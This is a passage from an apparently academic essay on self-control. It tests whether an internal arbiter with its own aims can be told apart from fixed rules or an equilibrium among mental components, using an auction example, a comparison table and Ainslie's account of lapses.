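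An arbiter's authority inside a mind could rest on similar expectations. If each component obeys because it expects the others to obey, the arbiter needs no enforcer above it. But the components might then behave the same way without the arbiter, which makes its existence harder to establish.

### Evidence for an arbiter with aims

Positing an arbiter with aims is justified if it leads to correct predictions that we would not get by assuming a fixed rule or an equilibrium among the components. Suppose we can change one thing at a time in the auction with A and B.

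| Change | Fixed rule | Equilibrium among components | Self-interested arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arbiter learns that B's value cannot exceed 1.5 | A still wins | A still wins | B wins |
| The arbiter starts to receive a private benefit of 0.3 when B wins | A still wins | A still wins | B wins |
| The components stop expecting one another to comply | No change if the rule is mechanical | Cooperation breaks down | No change if the arbiter can enforce its decision |

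The first row is the earlier case, in which a new belief about B raises B's virtual value above A's. In the second, the benefit adds 0.3 to B's virtual value of 0.4, and the total of 0.7 is again more than A's 0.6. The components' values and reports are the same in both cases, so only something that has an aim and acts on it would change the allocation.

Researchers can make comparisons like these in firms, where a chief executive's shareholding changes what she gains from a budget, and in software, where they can give a mediator a new objective and retrain it. The comparisons are much harder to make in a human mind, because nobody knows how to inform one system without informing the others.

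Lapses may offer a more practical test of theories of self-control. According to Ainslie, staying up on an ordinary Friday should make the novelist more likely to stay up again, but staying up on her birthday should have less effect because she can treat it as an exception. A planner that had decided in advance to permit one late night could choose either without weakening the rule.

The rule about treats suggests a test of the planner's own interests. If the planner could see for itself that a day had been hard, a benevolent planner would drop the hour of work, which leaves the person worse off by 1 and would no longer be needed to keep the doer honest. A planner that valued work for its own sake might still insist on it.
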